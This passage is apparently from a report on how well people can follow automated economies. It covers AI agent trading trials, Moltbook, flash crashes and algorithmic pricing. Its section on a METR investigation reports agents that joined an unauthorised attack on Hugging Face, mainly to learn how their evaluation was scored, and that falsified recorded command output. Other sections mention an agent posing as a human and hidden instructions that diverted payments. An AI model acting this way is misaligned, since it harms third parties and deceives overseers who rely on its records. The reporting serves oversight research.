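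The participants had less control over the bargaining than they might have expected. Some told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no significant effect on the chance of a sale. It also had no significant effect on the price once Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices. Anthropic doesn't think the agents were ignoring their instructions, because one of them haggled in the voice of a despondent cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked.

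Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, apologised for a delay and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. This is plausible, but it is still a guess, even though the company could read the whole message.

### A store and a café

The 2026 trials have involved more money. In April Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a credit card, a three-year lease and two human employees, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports. By September the store was losing money fast, and it had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

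Luna also made news when it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given repeated warnings, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, as Pandey (2026) explains in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

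The company's café in Stockholm has an agent called Mona. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, notes that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

The staff could discover these mistakes without a log because they knew what the kitchen contained and could see the eggs. A bad order for a financial product, or for a part that another program will install, might go unnoticed for much longer.

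### Larger groups

A shop with two or three agents is too small to show much about group behaviour. *Economy of Minds* is an artificial marketplace built by researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Its agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on a problem, and earn or lose money depending on what they contribute. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes how the agents gradually developed specialised roles. The researchers built the marketplace to help groups of agents solve hard problems, so an unplanned division of labour can be useful.

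In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a simplified model of a large economy in which random noise keeps the agents' behavior spread out. The preregistered tests found no population of language-model agents, at any level of capability, whose behavior stayed spread out in this way. An economist who relied on the model could therefore misjudge the market even if they understood each agent well. The agents' mistakes might also be less likely to cancel out than the model implies.

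### Who wrote Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language. Researchers could use the forum to observe a very large group of agents without an experimenter in charge, but they first had to work out how much of the activity came from people.

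*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to look for agents that people were prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly evenly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human prompting.

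Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1. The rest scored in between and could not be clearly classified. Li also traced six viral episodes, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages don't measure how much of the text people wrote. A person who tells an agent to post about religion may not write a word of the post. The method also leaves out more than 80% of the 55,932 agents because they posted too seldom. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the profile of the agent's owner, were unrelated to timing. Li infers that they measure different kinds of influence, but the same result would appear if timing were a poor measure of human involvement.

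A 44-hour shutdown provides better evidence, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, who were more likely to be prompting them too.

Other researchers have not settled whether the agents acted on their own. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and 175,036 agents and concludes that nobody can tell from the data whether a given agent was acting alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners set their agents' beliefs, style and topics in advance, and that some used them to send spam. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, day and night, which suggests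 automation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans took part, so its findings about agent society are hard to interpret.

People therefore probably started most of the famous episodes on Moltbook, though the share of the text they wrote remains unknown. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found shallow conversations, few mutual exchanges and a lot of formulaic text in the first three and a half days. In another study, which Li cites, about a third of the messages were copies of viral templates. The main difficulty was working out whether a program had made a decision or a person had made it through the program, and investigators of an automated market could face the same problem.

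### Reconstructing the motives of 1,200 agents

Jack Clark of Anthropic expects much of the internet to become like a room of strangers speaking a language people don't know. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) proposes "translation agents" to read these conversations for people. Six months later, investigators tried something similar.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks shared a message board without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to find out why.

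A person can follow a small group of agents just by watching it. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, did this with the AI Village, which began with four agents. The METR team had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, or word fragments, and AI agents did most of the reading. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

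The messages were hard to follow because they were mostly strings of abbreviations, task numbers and English words joined by underscores. The researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. But the messages weren't in a secret language, and the researchers could often work out what they meant from context.

The researchers could trace how some of the agents' customs began. One agent created a personal mailbox, but no other agent left a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list of messages too long and apparently came up with the same idea independently. Other agents copied it, and within days they had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work, though they didn't always obey them. Nobody had specified any of these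 conventions. In some cases the researchers could read an agent's reasoning when it adopted a convention, which is evidence that historians of human customs rarely have.

To study motives, the researchers had their analysis agents examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were the main ones:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
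|---|---|
| To learn how the evaluation was scored | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these results carefully. A few random errors would barely change a figure of 97 in 100, but the figure would be misleading if the analysis agents tended to see this motive where it was absent. The analysis agents judged it to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and searching for solutions or earlier records to be the main motive for about 30%, though METR found the two hard to separate. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the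 automated scorer.

The analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR didn't catch them lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

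The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. However, agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

Another weakness is that METR couldn't experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. Fish and colleagues had changed their pricing agents' notes to see whether the prices changed, whereas METR had to rely on what the agents in its study wrote, which may not reflect why they acted. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder reports that an investigation into such causes could take weeks or months.

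One of the investigators wrote, in a post reproduced by The Code, that the team had gained "some understanding of the events" but that such work looks likely to get harder. That assessment seems fair. In six days on site, three people reconstructed the main events of a week, which they say would have been impossible without AI. They were much more certain about what the agents did than about why they did it.

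### Small stakes and ageing models

Many of the mistakes in these trials will probably disappear as models improve. In the Microsoft market, hidden instructions in a seller's description often diverted every payment when GPT-4o did the buying, but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistakes such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove are therefore weak evidence about how agents will behave in a few years.

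Other results depend less on how capable the agents are. Two copies of a better model would still share any blind spots it had. Customers with cheaper agents could still get worse deals without knowing it, as long as some people could afford better ones. If obvious mistakes became rare, people would have fewer reasons to look for hidden ones.

The small stakes also affect the results. The reporters who talked one of Andon Labs' vending machines into giving away all its stock gained only the stock and material for an article. Agents that control large sums would attract professional criminals, though their owners would presumably also spend more to protect them.

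The trials were too short for the slower changes in the scenarios to occur. The buying and selling agents in Microsoft's market didn't learn from earlier transactions. Claudius didn't cause any shopkeeper to lose the skills needed to run a shop, and Anthropic could have closed the business at any time without harming anyone who depended on it.

The small trials were also unusually easy to supervise. Project Deal had fewer than three deals per participant, and a whole office of people was looking for Claudius's mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that dealings between agents could outnumber those that involve people, while existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough. In such an economy, an investigator would work more like METR, using models to do the reading, and those models might also be trading in the market.

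## What trading records show about flash crashes

Investigators of stock and futures markets have had much longer to practise than METR, and regulators can make firms hand over their trading records. Most of the programs in the best-known flash crashes seem to have followed rules that people wrote. The crashes therefore test how well people can follow a market of fairly simple but very fast programs.

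### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the US stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the two agencies' joint reports on the crash. The main joint report is dated 30 September 2010, and *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its timeline at length.

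Worries about Greek government debt had pushed share prices down for most of the day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned.

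The company left the selling to a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the company had sold on this scale before, but had combined trading by hand with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

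Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these firms bought about 3,300 more E-mini contracts than they sold, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down share prices too.

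Few other buyers were left, so the high-frequency traders began selling to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

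Many individual shares kept falling. Most high-frequency firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and the firms cut back or withdrew while they checked their data. Small investors had placed orders to sell if a price dropped far enough, and these still went through. Some were filled at a penny a share, against placeholder bids that dealers had not expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had nearly returned to their levels before the drop.

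### A selling rule that speeds itself up

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the feedback in the official explanation. The high-frequency traders' resales raised trading volume, and the sell program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

Suppose everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9% of that, or 1,800, in its first minute. If the buyers keep what they buy, total volume rises to 21,800 and the program sells 1,962 in the next minute. Its sales soon level off at about 1,980 a minute, so its own trades hardly speed up its selling.

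Now suppose the buyers don't want to hold the contracts, and each one changes hands five more times within the minute. The first 1,800 contracts add 10,800 to the volume, the program sells 2,772 in the second minute and 3,297 in the third, and its sales level off at about 3,900. In general,

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (N + (1 + k) × this minute's sales)

where N is the volume other people would have traded anyway and k is the number of times each contract is resold. Sales level off as long as 0.09 × (1 + k) is less than 1, which means fewer than about ten resales. With eleven resales, every contract the program sells leads it to sell another 1.08 a minute later. Its sales then grow until it has nothing left to sell.

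*What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, shows E-mini trading rising from 73,880 contracts in one five-minute period to 276,094 in another. Under the 9% rule, the program would sell about 6,600 contracts in the first period and 24,800 in the second, nearly four times as many, without anyone at the fund company deciding to sell faster.

However, the feedback can't explain the price on its own. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven, while the price was recovering. It was therefore selling about twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but the price rose because buyers had come back.

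### Seven years of explanations

Many people blamed computers before investigators had published much evidence. In a June 2010 survey reported in a presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed computers and high-frequency trading. CME Group, which earns fees from such trading, concluded within weeks that automated trading had helped to stabilise its market. Regulators had price and volume data on more than 19 billion shares by 18 May, but Euromoney's *FX comment* called the six working hypotheses in their preliminary report "not very illuminating".

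The September report attributed the crash to a large sale made regardless of price while traders were already nervous, followed by resales among high-frequency traders and a lack of other buyers. It drew partly on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent evidence.

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's confidential records of who bought and sold in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days and held very little compared with what it traded, both during the day and at the close. The 16 most active intermediaries, which they called High Frequency Traders, made up about 34% of trading volume on the first three days and 29% on the day of the crash.

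Second-by-second trading records show that High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both on ordinary days and during the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

On this evidence, the fastest programs did nothing unusual. Someone who had studied them from Monday to Wednesday would have known how they would behave on Thursday, but still might not have expected the crash. That person would have understood the programs without understanding the system as a whole, although the missing information was simply how large the sale was compared with what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

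In a May 2011 draft, the same researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the 2017 version, they report that these traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash, and they avoid causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other. These traders could have made the crash worse without changing how they traded, since trading that does little harm on a normal day can deepen a fall when there are few other buyers.

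In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 he had placed sell orders worth about $200 million, which his software replaced or modified 19,000 times. The CFTC said he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders, though the 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not establish that the spoofing caused the crash.

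There are reasons to doubt that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. He had used similar methods since 2009 without causing anything comparable, and by the government's own account he switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. But the data behind the 2017 study can't be used to test the accusation, because they cover only completed trades and spoofing consists of orders that never become trades.

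In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the fund company's own trades. They argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, so that traders stopped moving the selling pressure from one market to the other. They also found that about half of the fund company's orders were limit orders, which are posted as offers and wait for buyers, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The data company Nanex had argued that the fund company's program used only limit orders.

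| Account | Time after the crash | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC | 5 months | A large sale that ignored price, resales by high-frequency traders and missing buyers |
| Prosecutors and CFTC | 5 years | Sarao's spoofing contributed to the imbalance |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | 6 years (draft) | The link between futures and shares may have failed |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | 7 years (final version) | The sale was far larger than intermediaries were willing to absorb |

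These accounts mostly agree about what happened but differ over which condition to blame. The records can't settle this because nobody can rerun that afternoon without the fund company or without Sarao. Researchers also never obtained the code of most of the trading programs, so they had to infer the programs' rules from the trades. The crash was therefore hard to explain partly because the code was secret, and a government could have ended that secrecy by demanding the code.

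### Order routing and the failure at Knight Capital

A share in an American company trades on many exchanges at once. An order router is software that decides which exchange receives each part of an order. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and one exchange has 300 for sale at $20.00, a second has 500 at $20.01 and a third has plenty at $20.02. The router sends orders for 300, 500 and 200 shares, and the customer pays $20,009. Buying everything on the third exchange would have cost $20,020. Traders call the customer's order the parent and the smaller orders its children. The router has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops at 1,000.

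On 1 August 2012 a router at Knight Capital, a large American broker, stopped counting completed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but whose code it had left on the router's servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

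In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg but reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag started the new feature on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which sent out child orders without registering that the parent order was complete.

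From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read such messages. The market opened at 9:30, and senior employees soon saw shares piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit and couldn't stop orders. The account also collected shares from several sources, so they couldn't tell which source was causing the buildup.

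The engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The router had turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC's announcement (2013) describes as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

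The SEC was able to explain Knight's failure in a few paragraphs. None of the programs used machine learning, and any competent engineer could have understood each line of code. But the people who needed an explanation at 9:35 didn't have one, and their wrong guess made things worse. They lacked both time and knowledge that someone at the firm had once had. Knight had no written rules for testing unused code, and its descriptions of its own risk controls were incomplete and partly wrong.

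Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Some price movements end before anyone could react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and early 2011. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times in a row and fall by more than 0.8% within a second and a half. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger, and argued that below roughly this timescale the market behaves differently because only programs are responding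 to one another.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) had already offered a less dramatic explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, tracing most of the sudden jumps they studied to "intermarket sweep orders". An American rule normally bars an exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. A trader can avoid the delay this rule causes by using a sweep order, which goes straight to one exchange while the trader takes responsibility for dealing with better prices elsewhere.

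A single order can easily look like a crash. Suppose a share trades at $40 and one exchange has buyers for 100 shares at each cent from $40.00 down to $39.67. A sweep order to sell 3,400 shares instantly fills the buy orders at all 34 prices. The price ticks down 33 times and falls by just over 0.8%, which meets Johnson's definition.

The routing explanation is more convincing for most of these events, because it identifies the orders involved, whereas Johnson and colleagues inferred interaction between programs from the shape and timing of the price changes. Fast traders may still play a role, since an order can sweep through 34 prices only if there are few buyers at each, and fast traders often post small orders. According to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*, the SEC has proposed abolishing the rule about better prices. If sudden jumps become rarer after the rule has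 gone, that would support the routing explanation.

### A rally without a single cause

On 15 October 2014, the prices of American government bonds rose very quickly and then fell back, in a swing similar to the 2010 crash but in the opposite direction. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, which falls when their price rises, dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no important news arrived during those twelve minutes.

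Nine months later, staff from five agencies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, published *Joint Staff Report: The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They had detailed trading records and could sort accounts by type of owner. Firms that trade rapidly with their own money accounted for more than half the trading. Before the rally, traders had reduced the amounts they offered to buy or sell, so it took less trading than usual to move the price. During the rally, some banks' dealers withdrew or quoted much worse prices, while the fast firms kept trading, but in smaller amounts.

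The investigators found no single cause. They knew who had traded, when and at what price, but couldn't say why the rally began. Investigators of the 2010 crash could at least point to an enormous sale. The rally is therefore stronger evidence than the 2010 crash that good records may not lead to an explanation. It may still be understandable, because many small decisions can add up to a large movement without any one of them standing out. Such records also omit traders' reasons, whether the traders are people or programs.

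### More recent failures

A well-documented European flash crash began with a typing error. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The trader received a long list of warnings but could dismiss it without reading to the end. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells shares gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion of them before the trader cancelled the order. The main Swedish index dropped 6.8% in five minutes and soon recovered.

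A newer case comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers often bet with borrowed money and software automatically sells a customer's holdings once losses threaten to exceed the deposit. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods, such programs closed about $19 billion in bets in roughly a day. Each forced sale could lower prices and set off others, much as the fund company's program in 2010 reacted to trading it had helped cause. Some small coins briefly lost nearly all their value on particular exchanges, but Bitcoin regained only part of its loss, so not all of the decline was a flash crash.

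None of these cases shows how markets would behave if language-model agents did much of the trading. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a US House committee want the SEC to explain its position on agents that trade for small investors. Their concerns include who would be accountable. If many customers' agents run on the same model, they may all sell at once, and investigators would then have to explain sales that didn't follow from any rule a person had written.

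### Cheaper trading and quick recoveries

Crashes are a misleading sample of what trading software does, because ordinary trading days don't prompt inquiries. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tested the software's everyday effect in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which made trading by program easier. It introduced the change for a few groups of stocks at a time, so the researchers could compare stocks that had the new system with stocks still waiting for it. For large companies' shares, more automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which is one of the main costs of trading. The benefit was less clear for small companies. Even in its order against Knight, the SEC accepted that automation had made trading faster and lowered some costs.

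Automation hasn't clearly made breakdowns more common. The economists Gao and Mizrach examined American shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in market quality in every year. Outside the financial crisis, these had become less frequent since new trading rules took effect in the mid-2000s, and 2010 was not an unusually bad year. Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme price movements on the Nasdaq exchange and found that high-frequency traders usually cushioned them by trading against the movement, but only when a single stock was affected. When several stocks moved sharply at once, which is when a market most needs traders to take the other side, they added to the pressure.

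Prices also recovered quickly. The December 2010 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues puts the rebound in the E-mini at 23 minutes. Anyone who didn't trade that afternoon lost almost nothing. For those who did, the recovery came too late, and whether their trades stood depended on an arbitrary cutoff. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40, so someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not.

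The recovery depended on people's understanding of what companies were worth. Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at a penny a share. Investors could tell this was wrong without seeing any code, because they knew roughly what the company was worth from its clients and profits. Once firms had checked that their data were sound, people and programs that relied on such estimates had good reason to buy.

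### Sudden crashes and gradual loss

People have reconstructed these events fairly successfully, but slowly. Regulators took five months to explain 36 minutes of trading in 2010, and the SEC published its order on Knight's 45 minutes of trading more than 14 months afterwards. Such delays are not a serious problem when the purpose is to punish a firm or rewrite a rule, but they would be if a similar fault could occur again the next day.

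Economists have had less success at predicting flash crashes. Nobody publicly forecast the most famous one, on 6 May 2010, although economists already understood this type of crash. In 2008, Huang and Wang had published a model in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the intermediaries and causes a crash without any bad news. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara later reported that a measure of one-sided trading had been abnormal for hours before the 2010 crash, which would have made it a useful warning. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) and found that the measure peaked only after the crash.

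Flash crashes are weak evidence that people are losing the ability to follow an economy, mainly because people notice a crash when a price departs from what they believe is right and then returns. If people gradually lost their own idea of what things were worth, a wrong price might never return, and nobody would call it a crash. The loss could therefore proceed without a single flash crash. A market could also have many flash crashes while people's knowledge of companies and bonds stayed as good as ever.

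The obstacles were also different from those in the scenarios. Investigators in 2010 struggled with speed, secrecy and the number of records, problems that people can largely overcome. The scenarios depend on software with aims that nobody can read, on people losing their skills, and on firms and governments becoming unable to do without the software. An inquiry into one afternoon can't measure any of these. To detect a decline in understanding, researchers would have to compare similar events over many years and see whether explanations were taking longer or becoming less complete, but the events on record are too few and too different for that.

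Knight comes closest to a gradual loss of understanding. Its staff stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and broke it in 2005, and by 2012 nobody at the firm realized that the old flag was dangerous. They lost that knowledge over nine years in which the software seemed to work well. Knight discovered the gap because the fault cost it $10 million a minute, and it might have gone another nine years without noticing a fault that cost a few hundred dollars a day.

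## Prices set by software in real markets

Knight could see its losses, but a driver who overpays for petrol by two cents a litre gets no warning, because she never sees the price that stronger competition would have produced. Economists have to estimate that price, usually without having seen the software that set the actual one.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

Occasionally a price is so wrong that anyone can see it. In spring 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit fly biology, from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones each cost more than $1.7 million.

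Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is a rise of nearly 27% a day. On the day after the discovery, bordeebook was charging $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiply that by about 6.70, which gives the $23.7 million it reached on 18 April. If the climb began at around $135, it had gone on for 51 days by then.

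Both rules probably made sense to the people who chose them. Profnath seems to have wanted to price its copy just below the others. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and that it planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, as in the water-filter example. Neither program had an upper limit on its price.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Eisen thought somebody at Amazon had probably corrected the prices by hand, according to UPI (2011). But the second price is again 1.27 times the first, so bordeebook's program was probably still following its old rule, in which case only profnath's price had to be corrected by hand.

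Each seller could have looked up its own rule, but apparently neither was watching. Using only a web browser, Eisen understood the two programs together better than their owners did and could predict the next price to five significant figures. He could do this because the rules were fixed and each depended on a single public price. He expected markets with more than two such sellers to be harder to work out.

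### Higher prices without collusion

Simple rules can also raise prices by amounts that nobody would notice. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) studied the hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large American online retailers. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown write that some retailers updated their prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster ones reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less.

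Fast software may not be good for competition, though a shopper would probably conclude that it is. A small example, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose two shops sell the same allergy tablets and have no costs. At equal prices each sells 10 packs a day, and each dollar of price difference moves one sale a day from the more expensive shop to the cheaper one. If both set their prices at the same moment once a week, each will charge $10 and take $100 a day. A shop that charged $15 while its rival charged $10 would sell only 5 packs and take $75 a day.

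Now one shop buys software that resets its price within the hour. This fast shop's most profitable reply to a price P is (10 + P) / 2, which is $12.50 if the slow shop charges $15. The slow shop's manager notices that the fast shop always follows her price, so she charges $15, the price that earns her the most. She sells 7.5 packs and takes in $112.50, while the fast shop sells 12.5 packs and takes in $156.25. The average customer now pays $13.44 instead of $10.

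Nobody in this example made an agreement, threatened anyone or passed up a profit. Brown and MacKay (2023) show more generally that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium and worsen the price effects of mergers. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, add that a single firm can trigger these price increases by adopting better software. The drug prices are consistent with the model but don't prove it, since an efficient retailer might have both faster software and lower costs.

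The shops in the example understand their own pricing, and the slow shop has a good idea of how its rival sets prices. Customers see only that the fast shop is cheapest. A regulator who looked for collusion would correctly find none.

### German petrol stations

Germany is a good place to look for learned pricing outside the laboratory, because its petrol stations must report every price change to a federal database within a minute. The database doesn't record whether a person or a program chose the price.

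Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tried to infer which German fuel stations had adopted pricing software from the prices of about 16,000 stations between 2016 and 2018. They looked for abrupt breaks in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest break in each measure. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would qualify if it went from 6 price changes a day to 9 and, two weeks later, began to react to rivals in 54 minutes instead of 64. More than half of the adopters' breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, about when a trade magazine said the software had reached Germany.

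Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted the software. Brand headquarters often help pay for new technology, and conditions at one station are unlikely to influence that decision.

The average station earned a margin of 8.3 cents a litre over the wholesale price. The researchers treated each postcode as a market and found these changes:

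| Market | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | Not significant |
| Two or more stations | A given station | Up 0.9 cents (11%) for that station |
| Two stations | One of them | Not significant |
| Two stations | Both | Up 3.2 cents (38%) |

The result for stations without rivals is informative. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, those stations should have gained too.

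The researchers later changed how they identified adopters. They stopped using the size of price changes and added reactions to crude oil prices and local weather (Clark and Ershov 2023). The share of adopters fell from about 30% to about 20%, and the estimated average rise in margins grew from 9% to 15%. In the published study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still report that margins in two- and three-station markets rose only if every station adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%. The estimated average effect therefore depends a good deal on how adopters are defined, but the estimated effect when all stations in a small market adopt depends on it much less.

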